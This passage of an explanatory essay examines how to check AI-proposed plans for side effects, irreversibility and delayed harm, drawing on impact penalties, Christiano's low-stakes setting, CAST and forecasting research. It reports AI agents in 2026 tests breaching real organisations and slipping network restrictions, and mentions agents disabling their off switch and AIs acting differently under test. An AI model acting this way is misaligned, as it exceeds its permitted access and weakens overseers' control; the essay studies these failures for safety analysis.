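In that email, OpenAI wrote that it had found no evidence that the model accessed patient records, personal information or credentials. On September 28, OpenAI published *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), which apologised for the incidents and how they were handled. IT-Online's *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (2026) reports that the company still rules out access to individual records but lists credentials among the things the model retrieved. The email may have been accurate when OpenAI sent it, but anyone who read "no evidence" as "it did not happen" would have been wrong about the credentials.

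On July 21, OpenAI disclosed what its models had done to Hugging Face, which led Anthropic to start reviewing 141,006 of its own test runs two days later. By July 24, Anthropic had found six runs, the earliest from April, in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to three real organisations. When it published this on July 30, it had contacted two of the organisations, and neither had noticed anything. One was a security company that had no part in the test scenario and that the model did not know existed, so it is hard to see how anyone could have listed harm to it as a possible side effect beforehand.

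These figures give a rough test of the rule of three. Before the review, neither Anthropic nor its testing partner knew of a breach in any of the 141,006 runs. Anyone who had treated them as clean trials would have put the breach rate at no more than one in 47,000. The review found six breaches, or about one in 23,500 runs. The bound failed because nobody had checked the transcripts for breaches, though they had been recorded there all along.

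Google's case took the longest to become public. Xinhua's *Google's Gemini hacks 3 real companies in security test* (2026) reports that on Friday, September 18, Google confirmed that its Gemini model had accessed protected systems at three companies during a test in May. The confirmation followed a Wall Street Journal report, according to The Brussels Times' *Google's Gemini accessed three external computers guessing login credentials during test*. Qazinform's *Google says Gemini breached 3 companies during security test* reports that the testing company, Irregular, had informed Google at the end of July, and that Google judged that it did not have to tell the public because Gemini's safety mechanisms had stopped the model.

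Irregular had also run the tests in which Anthropic's models caused breaches. *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Irregular confirmed these breaches and the ones Google, OpenAI and Meta disclosed from its tests were all part of the same issue. Trials at different developers may therefore not be independent. Clean records at all four would have looked like four separate pieces of evidence, even though a single fault at one supplier could spoil all of them. Four of Anthropic's six runs also came from the same scenario and hit the same organisation.

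The known harm from these incidents is modest, but the public record includes only the side effects that someone has found. Google says its model did no damage, and OpenAI has found no sign that anyone's medical records were opened. OpenAI is still investigating, however. Mediafax's *OpenAI suspendă activitățile de antrenare ale celor mai avansate modele AI* reports that the company has notified dozens of outside organisations and expects its review to take months. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI’s rogue AI agents reached at least 12 more websites, researchers say*, describes independent researchers tracing further unauthorised activity to agents that seem to be OpenAI's. Outlook India's *In America, OpenAI's "Rogue" AI Agents Are Now Showing Up* also reports that researchers at Transluce found signs of a failed attempt to break into a US Education Department website.

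### Naming the harms that matter

Most people don't care about every consequence of a plan, so an engineer might propose listing the few side effects that would be serious and checking only for those. The company could list blackouts, overheated lines, loss of supply to hospitals and failure to restart, and ignore the rest.

Listing specific harms makes a safety claim much easier to check, because it replaces one open-ended claim with a few ordinary ones, and people know where to look for each. The same statistics also apply to the whole list. If someone checks for every listed harm after each of 3,000 trials and finds none, the combined rate of all of them is at most about 0.1%, however long the list. In *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018) agree that fixed constraints work well when designers know exactly what an agent must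 avoid.

Anthropic's review shows how much easier side effects are to find when people know what to look for. Breaches had gone unnoticed since April, but once the company knew to look for models reaching the internet, it found all three incidents within two days. OpenAI also detected an incident quickly, after months of attention to agents leaving their test environments. On September 20, one of its agents got past network restrictions and contacted an outside chatbot. Monitoring caught this about 15 minutes later, according to Mediafax, and a human reviewer was looking at it three minutes after that.

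The same episode shows that a named harm can still be missed. The run continued for about two and a half hours before anyone stopped it. OpenAI also found other cases that its monitoring had rated as less serious than they were. In some of them, the agent had reached the outside world but failed to get the information it was looking for, and this failure was mistaken for a sign that it had not reached the outside world.

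An older weakness is that people draw up the list of possible harms from the ones they already know about. Around 1930, chemists introduced chlorofluorocarbons as refrigerants because the gases then in use could poison people or catch fire. The new compounds did neither, so they had none of the harms anyone would have thought to list. In 1974, Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland worked out that the compounds could destroy the ozone layer, which more careful testing for poison and fire would not have revealed.

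The engineer can improve the proposal by listing the routes harm would have to take instead of the harms themselves. A test machine with no internet connection can't damage a company over the internet, even one nobody has heard of. Anthropic says that validating every internet path beforehand is one of the measures that could have prevented its incidents or made them less likely. This is probably the best approach available for an agent that doesn't need access to the outside world.

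Blocking a route to harm helps much less when the plan needs that route. OpenAI's agent was supposed to look up published statistics online, so a rule against contacting government websites would have prevented the work along with the harm. Similarly, the grid plan has to act on the grid. Small staged trials can limit how much goes wrong at once, and a formal proof could rule out many harms together if its description of the world were right. Otherwise, the company has to rely on a list of possible harms, which is only as good as its writers' knowledge of what such plans can do. That list may be quite good for a plan like last year's but poor for one an AI found by exploring options that engineers had not.

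### Penalising impact

Researchers have also tried to discourage side effects without listing specific harms, by penalizing an agent for changing the world more than its task requires. The agent's score is its task reward minus β times the penalty, where designers choose the number β to set how much the penalty counts.

Krakovna and colleagues proposed a penalty called relative reachability. It compares the actual state of the world, s, with a baseline state, s′, such as the state the world would be in if the agent had done nothing:

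d(s; s′) = (1/N) × the sum over all states x of max(R(s′; x) − R(s; x), 0)

Here N is the number of possible states, and R(s; x) is how easily the agent can get from s to x, on a scale from 0 to 1. The penalty is the average loss of options.

Suppose a room has five squares to stand on and one vase, which is either whole or broken, so there are ten possible states. While the vase is whole, the agent can reach all ten, since it can always break the vase later. Once the vase is broken, it can reach only five, so the penalty is 5/10, or 0.5. With two vases there are twenty states, and the penalty is 0.5 for breaking one vase and 0.75 for breaking both. If β is 10, breaking the single vase takes 5 points off the agent's score, so the agent would walk round it. But it would still break an egg, at a similar penalty, to make an omelette worth 50 points.

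Attainable utility preservation is similar, but it penalises changes in how well the agent could pursue a set of other goals, often chosen at random. An agent that breaks the vase can no longer do well at any goal that needs a vase.

Krakovna and colleagues tested several baselines in simulated worlds of a few squares each, and the choice of baseline greatly affected how the agents behaved. In one world, a dish of sushi moves along a conveyor belt towards a customer. When the baseline was the starting state, agents with either of these penalties took the sushi off the belt, because a customer eating it would change the world irreversibly. In another, the agent earned a reward for saving a vase from falling off a belt. When the baseline was what would have happened if the agent had never acted, some versions collected the reward and then put the vase back on the belt to break. Comparing each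 action with doing nothing at that step avoided both problems, as long as the comparison included delayed effects.

In another test, which measured side effects against what would have happened if the agent had never acted, agents penalised only for lost options disabled their own off switch. Penalising every change, including gains, prevented this but can make an agent worse at bringing about changes that people want. The paper does not claim a complete solution, and notes that the exact calculation is impractical outside such small worlds.

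*SafeLife 1.0* (2019) introduced a larger test world, a game built on Conway's Game of Life, in which patterns of cells live and die by simple rules. The paper called side effects a large and unsolved problem and said both measures needed more research before they could handle large, changing environments. A year later, Turner and colleagues applied attainable utility preservation to four SafeLife tasks. An agent that preserved its ability to pursue a single randomly generated goal completed its task and avoided many side effects, with modest overhead. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) notes that this was a harder test than the earlier small worlds, which had one immediate side effect per level, because SafeLife offers many opportunities for side effects and the disorder spreads over time.

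This is the best evidence for the proposal, because it suggests that a penalty can discourage harms that nobody has named. The penalty changes which plans an agent prefers, but it does not show whether a particular plan is free of side effects. The agents in SafeLife avoided many side effects but not all, and the researchers could tell because they could see everything in the simulated world.

If the electricity company uses its predictor to calculate the penalty for the grid plan, the penalty will cover only changes that the predictor represents. If the predictor's description of the grid leaves out the ageing of transformers, a plan that wears them out will score as harmless. Krakovna and colleagues gave their agents a perfect model for working out what would happen if the agents did nothing, but the company has no such model.

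The company also has no good way to set β. If it is too low, the agent breaks the vase, and if it is too high, the agent never makes the omelette. Krakovna and colleagues tried eight values from 0.1 to 300 in each world and kept the one that did best on a score hidden from the agent, which reflected everything the designers wanted, including avoiding side effects. To calculate such a score for its grid plan, the company would already need to know whether the plan would do harm.

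## Irreversible actions, where the result comes too late to correct the choice

An action is irreversible if nobody can undo or repair its harm after noticing it. Trying such an action can be useless as a check on its safety, even when the result is immediate and obvious. Suppose an AI tells an electricity company that the valley below its dam is empty, and the company opens the gates. Within an hour the company knows for certain that the claim was wrong, but only because the flood has killed people who were living there.

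An action is irreversible if its effects cannot be undone, however small they are or however quickly they appear. A family that deletes its only copy of a photograph has lost it for good, while a company that loses a billion pounds on a bad contract may get the money back in court. A river that a power station has slowly warmed may also recover once the station closes. Preparation can make an action reversible. If the family had kept a backup, deleting the photograph would have been a minor nuisance.

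### When retraining is enough

Paul Christiano proposed in 2021 that researchers start with an easier version of the alignment problem, which he calls the low-stakes setting. A setting is low-stakes if a few decisions cannot do serious harm before people correct the system. People then care only about the system's average behavior over periods much longer than it takes to collect new data and retrain it.

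Suppose the company uses an AI to schedule visits by its meter readers. When the company expands into a new town, the AI may misjudge the traffic and waste some afternoons. The company records which visits ran late and retrains the AI on them, and the schedules improve without anyone having to predict what would be unusual about the town. AI systems often do badly in situations unlike their training data, but here people can let the mistakes happen and learn from them.

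Christiano gives the idea a mathematical form. Let ρ be the most that any one decision can affect the final outcome, k the number of decisions that pass before retraining can take account of a result, and T the total number of decisions. The aim is to keep the total loss, compared with an AI that does what people want, within a constant multiple of

ρ × k × √T.

Suppose a bad schedule costs at most £1 and retraining lags by ten decisions. If we ignore the constant, the limit on the total cost is £1,000 after 10,000 decisions, or 10p per decision. After a million decisions it is £10,000, or 1p per decision. The total keeps growing, but the average cost per decision shrinks towards zero.

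For an AI that controls the dam, one decision might cost £1 billion. The same formula then allows a loss of £10 trillion over a million decisions, so meeting it would not be reassuring. Retraining could still teach the AI not to repeat its first disaster, but that disaster might be the only one that mattered. Retraining might also become impossible if the AI's decisions let it corrupt the training process or take resources out of human control.

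Mathematicians can prove limits of this form for simple learning problems, but not for neural networks. Christiano expects something similar to hold for neural networks, based on the experiments he knows of. He also assumes that people can train the AI on a good enough objective. Low stakes make mistakes tolerable without making the results informative. For example, if the vault's owner retrained her AI every night on camera footage, she would be teaching it to produce footage that looks good.

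He also warns that even a world of low-stakes decisions could be very dangerous. Enough safeguards could force any large change to happen in tiny pieces over thousands of days, but things could still go badly wrong if people could not understand the pieces. In an interview with Filan, he describes people gradually losing track of what is going on, like a rich man who gives orders to his subordinates and can never find out why nothing happens.

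He says in the same interview that two things could make this hard to reverse. People may have no other way to get the work done as efficiently, and the AI systems may come to control the means people would have used to give the work to someone else. The electricity company could run into the first problem without any hostile AI. If it gives the AI one more control-room task each month, it can take back any single task within a day while the engineer who used to do it still works there. After ten years those engineers have retired, and the company can no longer take back all the tasks at once, even though it could have reversed each handover when it made it.

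### What it is worth to wait

Economists have studied irreversible choices since the 1970s, starting with roads and dams that would destroy landscapes. Henry (1974), in *Investment decisions under uncertainty*, considered a ring road around Paris that would go through public forests. He showed that planners who replace uncertain quantities with their averages will choose the irreversible option too often, even if they don't dislike risk. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, similarly concluded that uncertainty about environmental costs can be a reason to restrict a development.

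Suppose a company has a plan with a 95% chance of being good, worth +10, and a 5% chance of being bad, worth −100. Abandoning the plan is worth 0. The company can act now, or wait while it runs a test, which subtracts 1 from the final value.

| What the company does | Calculation | Average value |
|---|---|---|
| Acts now and cannot stop the harm | 0.95 × 10 − 0.05 × 100 | 4.5 |
| Waits for a test that reveals the truth | 0.95 × 10 − 1 | 8.5 |
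| Waits for a test that cannot tell | 0.95 × 10 − 0.05 × 100 − 1 | 3.5 |
| Acts now, watches, and stops any harm at −5 | 0.95 × 10 − 0.05 × 5 | 9.25 |

Acting now is worth 4.5 points on average, but waiting for a good test is worth almost twice as much, because the company can then drop the plan if it is bad. The information adds 5 points (5% of 100), and getting it subtracts 1. A planner who checks only that the average is above zero would act now. Bernanke (1980), in *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Cyclical Investment*, states the general rule that one should invest only when deferring the project would lose more than the expected value of the information gained by waiting.

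Waiting helps only if some observation can distinguish the good case from the bad one. Spending a month watching a camera that would show a diamond either way loses 1 point and gains nothing. But even an imperfect test can make waiting worthwhile. If the test never raises a false alarm and detects a fraction d of bad plans, waiting is worth 3.5 + 5d points, which is more than acting now if d exceeds 20%.

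The last row of the table has the best result, so caution does not always mean waiting. If the company can see the harm starting and halt it, it does better by acting at once than by paying for even a perfect test. This holds even if the attempt to halt the harm sometimes fails and the full loss of 100 follows, as long as the attempt succeeds more than about 84% of the time. Much of the value of a good off switch is that it lets people use a plan without first proving it safe.

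The case for waiting also weakens as the loss from delay grows. If waiting lost the company 6 points instead of 1, it should act now, even if the test were perfect. Delay can itself cause irreversible harm, as when patients die while a drug is still in trials. *The Irreversibility Effect Revisited* finds that the tendency to favour flexible options holds more widely than economists had generally recognised, but fails under some preferences about how to spread benefits over time. That complication does not arise in the example, because the company carries out either the whole plan or none of it.

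### Whether a bomb would set fire to the air

In the summer of 1942, physicists planning the first atomic bomb had to judge a safety claim that they could not safely test by exploding one. At a meeting in Berkeley, Edward Teller raised the possibility that the heat of the explosion would make nitrogen nuclei in the air fuse. Each fusion would release more energy, which might heat the surrounding air enough to spread the reaction around the world. The physicists also worried that hydrogen in water might fuse.

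Robert Oppenheimer took the worry to his superior, Arthur Compton. According to *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb* (Ord, 2022), Compton later recalled thinking that it would be better to accept Nazi rule than to risk ending humanity. Nobody could settle the matter by exploding a bomb, because if the claim of safety was false, no one would be left to use the result. A much smaller explosion would not have settled it either, because it would not have reached the same temperature.

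The physicists therefore had to rely on an argument. Hans Bethe, who led the theory division at Los Alamos, estimated that a chain reaction was very unlikely. Emil Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Teller set out the reasoning in a classified report, LA-602, in August 1946. Its main steps were these:

1. The burning can spread only if newly heated air gains energy from fusion faster than it loses energy.
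2. The main gain comes from pairs of nitrogen nuclei, which release up to 17.7 million electronvolts when they react.
3. The nuclei share this energy with electrons, and the electrons give it off as X-rays. Air is transparent to these X-rays, so the energy escapes.
4. At every temperature the three considered, the losses were greater than the gains.

They called the ratio of losses to gains the "safety factor". Because they did not know how readily nitrogen nuclei fuse, they chose assumptions that exaggerated the danger. In one version of the calculation, they assumed that any two nuclei that touched would react. The losses still exceeded the gains, although the safety factor fell as the temperature rose. They concluded that it was unreasonable to expect the reaction to spread, but that more work was highly desirable because the argument was complex and lacked a satisfactory experimental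 basis.

That report came a year after the first nuclear explosion, the Trinity test of July 1945. Wiescher and Langanke (2024) write in *Manhattan Project astrophysics* that no one had measured the relevant reactions at the time of the test. By Compton's account, he and Oppenheimer had agreed in 1942 that more experiments were needed. The experiments came in the early 1950s, when Oak Ridge National Laboratory built an accelerator partly for this purpose. They showed that nitrogen nuclei fuse less readily than assumed in the report.

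Trinity's outcome did test the prediction, but only for bombs of about its own size. It released the energy of 20 kilotons of TNT, while a hydrogen bomb the Soviet Union exploded in 1961 released 50 megatons, 2,500 times as much. Wiescher and Langanke say the fear of a chain reaction persisted throughout the testing programme.

This was a good argument by most standards. It used well-understood physics and erred towards overestimating the danger wherever its authors were unsure, and later measurements supported it. Ord criticises how the scientists checked it before Trinity. Secrecy ruled out outside review, and scientists who wanted their country to have the bomb were open to motivated thinking. He suggests that an independent team could have worked on the problem, and a "red team" could have made the strongest case against going ahead.

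He also points to a later mistake, in the 1954 Castle Bravo hydrogen bomb test. Scientists at Los Alamos expected the bomb to yield about 5 megatons, but it yielded 15. They had assumed that lithium-7, one form of lithium in the fuel, would contribute nothing, but it contributed more energy than the form they had counted on. The fallout irradiated the crew of a Japanese fishing boat, one of whom died.

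An error of a factor of three matters less to an argument with a wide margin than to a prediction of an exact yield. But the Castle Bravo calculation went wrong because it left out a reaction, and pessimistic assumptions about the reactions a calculation includes don't protect against one it leaves out. Wiescher and Langanke note that LA-602 also left out a reaction, in which neutrons from the bomb turn nitrogen into carbon-14. This reaction could not have set fire to the air, but weapons tests caused it on a large scale, and the share of carbon-14 in the atmosphere doubled in the 1960s.

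### When the argument is less reliable than its answer

Suppose an AI gives the company a detailed argument that its plan has only a one-in-a-billion chance of wrecking the grid beyond repair. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, point out that such a figure is the chance of catastrophe if the argument is sound. Write X for the catastrophe and A for the argument being sound. The chance that the company needs is

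P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A).

In their example, the argument gives a risk of one in a billion, there is a one-in-a-thousand chance that the argument is flawed, and the chance of catastrophe if it is flawed is also one in a thousand. Then

P(X) = 10⁻⁹ × 0.999 + 10⁻³ × 10⁻³ ≈ 1.001 × 10⁻⁶.

The risk is about one in a million, a thousand times the stated figure, and almost all of it comes from the possibility that the argument is flawed. Refining the calculation until it gave one in a trillion would barely change the risk. The same chance of a flaw would hardly matter for an argument that put the risk at 10%.

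If a risk is estimated at one in a billion, a flaw is more likely to mean that the risk is higher than stated, because it can't be much lower but could be much higher. For most estimates, a flaw could just as easily mean that the risk is lower.

The chance of a flaw may be higher than one in a thousand. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that between one in 1,000 and one in 100 biomedical papers would be retracted if every journal received as much scrutiny as the top ones, and many flawed papers are never retracted. Longer arguments are also more likely to contain an error. A safety analysis for the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider, a particle accelerator in New York State, put the risk of one type of disaster below two in a billion per year. If each of the analysis's roughly 30 steps had a one-in-10,000 chance of containing an error, the chance of at least one error would be about 0.3%.

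The safety case for that collider had a gap. Part of the case was that cosmic rays had been causing similar collisions for billions of years without destroying the Earth. In 2005, when the collider had been running for five years, Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom pointed out that people would find their own planet intact whether such disasters were common or rare, because no one would be left to observe a destroyed one. The Earth's survival was therefore much weaker evidence than it seemed. Their own analysis, which corrected for this, put the risk below one in a trillion per year, so the gap had not led people to overlook a serious danger.

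The formula's weak point is P(X | not A), the chance of disaster if the argument fails, because anyone can choose a value that gives the answer they want. Ord and colleagues admit that people have very little idea what this value is for the Large Hadron Collider (LHC), a larger accelerator near Geneva. They calculate that if society would accept 1,000 expected deaths from running the LHC, and the safety argument had a one-in-10,000 chance of being flawed, the value would have to be below 0.15% for the risk to be acceptable. They think it too bold to assume this without further argument. A physicist who thought almost any flaw would be harmless could reasonably disagree.

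The formula is more useful for identifying figures to ignore. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) reports that a physicist who worked on the LHC's safety spoke of probabilities below 10⁻⁴⁰. No human argument is anywhere near that reliable, so the figure is almost no help in judging how large the remaining risk is.

Some people worry that this reasoning would forbid everything, since nobody can prove that dropping a pencil won't destroy the world. Ord and colleagues answer that without a plausible mechanism, not dropping the pencil seems just as likely to destroy it, so the two risks cancel out. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) considers a related objection, Pascal's mugging, in which anyone could get an action banned by alleging a large enough disaster. It replies that the claimed probabilities of disaster from AI are far from tiny. That may answer the objection for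 AI as a whole, but not for an individual plan whose risk is very small.

A better way to reduce the risk is to find another argument that would hold even if the first failed. If two independent arguments each have a one-in-a-thousand chance of being flawed, the chance that both are flawed is one in a million, and the added risk in the example above falls from one in a million to about one in a billion. The LHC's safety analysis took a similar approach to black holes. The first argument was that they would evaporate almost at once. If they did not, they would probably keep their electric charge, and then cosmic rays would already have revealed any danger. If that was wrong too, fast-growing black holes would have destroyed dense stars that astronomers can still see.

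An AI could write the company a hundred arguments in an afternoon, but they would probably not be independent. If they all relied on the same description of the grid, and that description had a one-in-10,000 chance of being badly wrong, the chance that they all shared a flaw would be at least one in 10,000.

### Pilots, simulations and staged rollouts

Engineers rarely have to carry out a plan all at once or not at all. They can simulate it, try it in one place, and then extend it in stages, stopping if anything goes wrong. If this always worked, it would turn every irreversible choice into a series of low-stakes ones.

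Trying a plan on a small scale first often works. A software company can send an update to 1% of its users, watch for crashes, and restore the old version within minutes. In the earlier example, suppose a pilot loses 1 point to delay and exposes the company to 1% of the possible harm. If the pilot shows whether the plan is bad, it is worth about 8.45 points, almost as much as a perfect test that carries no risk. It is hard to think of a better method when the harm grows steadily with the size of the trial and people can see and repair it.

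If the harm appears only at full scale, however, the pilot will go well whether the plan is good or bad, and the pilot's value falls to about 3.5. Suppose a grid has ten districts that each keep 100 megawatts in reserve, and the worst likely breakdown would need 300 megawatts from their combined reserves. The AI's plan saves money by cutting each district's reserve to 20 megawatts. With the plan running in one district, the grid still has 920 megawatts in reserve. With eight districts it has 360, still enough. With nine it has 280, and a breakdown that needs 300 would cause a blackout. Someone who counted only blackouts would have seen no warning of this in the first eight stages.

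An engineer who recorded the total reserve would have seen it fall by 80 megawatts at each stage and could have stopped in time. So a staged rollout can reveal a threshold in advance if people measure the quantity that is approaching it. But they have to know which quantity to measure, and the AI may have found its savings in a part of the system that nobody measures.

Some actions can't be tested safely on a small scale, because even a small trial of something that spreads by itself may be irreversible. In 1859, a landowner in the Australian state of Victoria released about two dozen rabbits for hunting, and within decades they had spread across much of the continent. Publishing the weights of an AI model (the numbers that determine how it behaves) is similar, because the first person to download them can copy them to everyone else.

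Other risks concern events that happen only once. Chichilnisky and Heal (1993) make this point about climate change. Doctors can estimate a health risk by counting cases, but nobody can run the Earth's climate many times and count the disasters. Even when trials can be repeated, n trials without a failure show only that the failure rate is probably below about 3/n. An AI may also behave differently in a pilot test if it recognises the test.

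Simulations put nothing real at risk, but like any forecast they can be wrong. If the Castle Bravo team had simulated their bomb a million times while treating lithium-7 as inert, every run would have given the wrong yield. Ord and colleagues recommend comparing a simulation with smaller events that have already happened. If a model of the grid also predicts how often minor faults occur, the company can check those predictions against its maintenance records. Good agreement would make the model more credible, but more for minor faults than for a collapse of the whole network.

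People can sometimes test a premise safely when they can't test the conclusion. The Oak Ridge physicists fired nitrogen nuclei at nitrogen in an accelerator and measured how often they fused, without putting the atmosphere at risk. The company could similarly disconnect one transformer and run it hot in a laboratory until it failed. Such experiments are among the best tools for irreversible choices, but someone still has to argue that the premises tested are the ones that matter.

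Each stage of a rollout must also last long enough for the harm to appear. If the company waits a month between districts, it can catch a fault that shows up within a week, but transformers that wear out over ten years will look healthy at every stage.

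## Delayed consequences and the short-term signs that stand in for them

A fully repairable harm can go unnoticed until people have spent years repeating the decision that caused it. Suppose the electricity company's plan wears out a transformer in ten years instead of forty. The company can replace one worn transformer as a routine expense, so running one hot is not irreversible. But if it extends the plan to 50 more transformers every month, it will have 6,000 on the plan when the first ones fail. It may then be unable to replace thousands within a few years, because factories can build only so many.

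Delay is harmful because it lets mistakes accumulate. In Christiano's limit for low-stakes settings, ρ × k × √T, k is the delay, counted in decisions. With a k of ten, the limit for 10,000 of the company's meter-reading schedules was £1,000. If a bad schedule took 3,650 decisions to show its effects, the limit would be £365,000. That limit would guarantee nothing, because the company could lose at most £1 on each schedule, or £10,000 in total.

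Waiting a month for a result can be worthwhile, but waiting ten years rarely is, so people look for something they can measure sooner.

### When an early measurement can replace a late outcome

A surrogate is an early measurement that people use in place of a later outcome. Cancer researchers may measure whether a tumour shrinks instead of waiting to see how long patients live. The electricity company could test the oil in its transformers, because ageing insulation leaves chemical traces there years before it fails.

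A good surrogate has to do more than predict the outcome. Grey hair predicts death fairly well, but dyeing it does not make anyone live longer. Prentice (1989), in *Surrogate endpoints in clinical trials*, proposed a stricter criterion. Write A for the treatment, S for the history of the surrogate so far, and Y for the later outcome. The criterion is then, in essence,

P(Y | S, A) = P(Y | S).

The surrogate must reflect the treatment's whole effect on the outcome, so that once we know how the surrogate has behaved, learning which treatment the patient received does not help us predict the outcome.

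The oil test would meet this criterion if the plan harmed transformers only by ageing their insulation. But the plan might also switch them more often, which wears out moving contacts in a way the test doesn't detect. Among transformers with clean oil, 2% might fail within ten years under the old way of running the grid and 20% under the new plan. Clean oil would then be much less reassuring under the new plan, even though the test still measured the insulation perfectly.

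To find this out directly, the company would need to know how transformers with clean oil fare after ten years on the plan, which is the information it hoped to do without. Molenberghs et al. (2002) note that Prentice's criteria are not straightforward to verify in medicine either. They add that the criteria are equivalent to his definition of a surrogate only when the outcomes are binary.

Economists have tried to make the criterion easier to meet by combining several early measurements. In *The Surrogate Index*, Athey, Chetty and colleagues (2019) use older data that include both early and late outcomes to estimate how the early measurements predict the late outcome. They then predict the late outcome for each person in a new experiment and compare the average predictions for treated and untreated people. The difference equals the true long-term effect if the late outcome is independent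 of the treatment once the early measurements are known, and if those measurements predict the late outcome in the new experiment as they did in the older data.

The method did well on a job-training programme in California. Using employment rates from only the first six quarters, Athey and colleagues could have estimated the programme's effect on average employment over nine years, with standard errors 35% smaller. They could confirm this because the nine years had already passed. Job training is also familiar, and it mostly affects later employment through earlier employment. Older data would be a poorer guide to a grid plan unlike any the company had tried.

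### The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial

In one well-documented medical case, a surrogate improved while the outcome got worse. A heart attack often damages the heart's electrical system and causes extra beats. *How to Assess the Epistemic Wrongness of Sponsorship Bias?* explains that these beats can degenerate into ventricular fibrillation, in which the heart quivers instead of pumping. So drugs that suppressed the extra beats seemed likely to prevent sudden deaths.

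The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial tested this. According to Veeva's *Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST)*, 27 clinical centres began enrolling patients in June 1987. Each patient first took the drugs openly, so that doctors could see whether one suppressed the extra beats. About three quarters responded, and only they entered the main trial, where they received either a drug or a placebo at random. Neither patients nor doctors knew which.

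In April 1989, the investigators stopped giving two of the drugs, encainide and flecainide, because too many of the patients taking them had died. NEJM Journal Watch's *Final report CAST study* gives the final counts, after an average of ten months:

| Group | Patients | Deaths | Share who died |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encainide or flecainide | 755 | 63 | 8.3% |
| Placebo | 743 | 26 | 3.5% |

The drugs caused about 48 extra deaths for every 1,000 patients. Yet every patient who took them in the main trial had already shown the improvement in heart rhythm that doctors wanted. The drugs must have increased deaths in some way that the count of extra heartbeats did not capture, which Prentice's criterion does not allow. *Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial* (1991) states that the mechanism was unknown.

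Watching for milder problems would not have helped much, because fainting, heart failure and new heart attacks were about as common in patients on the drugs as in those on the placebo. Individual doctors would also have struggled to notice the extra deaths. A doctor who gave the drugs to 20 such patients would expect 1.7 deaths in ten months instead of 0.7, and one more death among people who had recently had heart attacks would not be surprising. The trial revealed the harm because it compared deaths in two large groups that differed only by chance and in whether they received the drugs.

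The investigators went on testing the remaining drug, moricizine, and stopped that part of the trial in August 1991, again because of excess deaths.

Surrogates can still be useful. Doctors have good reason to rely on blood pressure as a surrogate for strokes, because many trials of different drugs counted strokes and found that lowering blood pressure prevents them. But a surrogate becomes credible only after people have waited for the outcome in earlier cases, and it stays credible only for treatments that work in a similar way.

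### From months to decades

The electricity company might instead ask an AI how its plan will have affected the grid by 2056. Nobody can score the answer until then, so the company may judge the AI by its record on questions that resolve within months. The company is then using short-range accuracy as a surrogate for long-range accuracy.

AI systems have become very good at short-range forecasting. In October 2025, *How well can large language models predict the future?* by Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger reported that superforecasters, people with exceptional records in forecasting contests, were still modestly ahead of the best language models. By July 2026, the leading AI systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*. On September 5, an AI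 won the Metaculus Cup, a seasonal forecasting contest, for the first time, according to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*.

*Not So Fast*, from Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, disputes some of this, objecting that ForecastBench compares new AI systems with human forecasts collected in 2024. The Institute acknowledges that this comparison becomes less reliable over time, and planned a new round of human forecasts for autumn 2026. Even a clear AI victory would mostly show skill at forecasting the near future. The Metaculus Cup questions all resolved by September, and Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* points out that the resolved questions on ForecastBench skew towards the shortest horizons.

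Forecasts generally become less accurate the further ahead they are made. In *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future* (2025), language models' accuracy fell gradually from month to month on questions about May to August 2025. But a 2015 study described by Hindustan Times found that superforecasters could distinguish what would happen from what would not 300 days ahead as reliably as ordinary forecasters could 60 days ahead. This is some evidence that skill carries over to longer periods, though 300 days is much shorter than thirty years.

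Errors that hardly affect a short forecast can ruin a long one. An AI might model today's power grid perfectly, yet each month there could be a 1% chance of a change it has not allowed for, such as a war or a new technology. Three months would pass without such a change 97% of the time, so the AI would have an excellent record on three-month questions, but the chance of thirty years without one would be less than 3%. Some long-range claims are less exposed to surprises. Demographers can estimate the number of 40-year-olds in 2056 fairly well, because those people are already alive.

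Judging AIs by their short-range forecasts could even lead people to choose the wrong one. In *Is Capability a Liability?*, Merrill, Lee and Karger (2026) gave language models written reports on computer strategy games in progress and asked them to predict quantities such as a civilisation's treasury or population. Across 28 models, the rank correlation between general capability and forecast quality was +0.67 at the shortest horizon and −0.42 at the longest, so more capable models usually did better at short range and worse at long range. The 95% confidence interval for the long-range correlation only just excludes zero, but the team found a similar reversal between forecasts two weeks and several months ahead in American measles records from 1928 to 1962.

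The cause seems to be growth that speeds up and then ends abruptly. More capable models detected the growth and extended it further, so their high estimates were much too high once it ended. In one test, Claude Opus 4.6 forecast prices during Brazil's hyperinflation of the 1980s. It noted that a currency reform might stabilise prices but still followed the trend, and its middle estimates were about seven million times too high.

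Weaker models do not always make better long-range forecasts. On simulated series that grew in a straight line before crashing, more capable models remained better even at the longest horizon. Telling the models that they were looking at COVID-19 cases also removed the reversal for COVID-19, although similar information did nothing for hyperinflation. But the company may well be asking about accelerating growth, for instance in demand from data centres, and the usual benchmarks would not reveal a reversal there. On yes-or-no questions about the same games, more capable models looked better at long range too. Such questions test whether a forecast falls on the right side of a threshold, but not how far off it is.

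The company also wants to know what will happen if it adopts the plan, and AI systems have been worse at such conditional questions. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* reports that the Forecasting Research Institute found a significant gap about a year earlier, and that experts there expect it to narrow gradually. Even an accurate conditional forecast can mislead. If companies adopt drastic savings plans mainly when they are already in trouble, blackouts will be more common among companies with such plans, whether or not the plans cause any.

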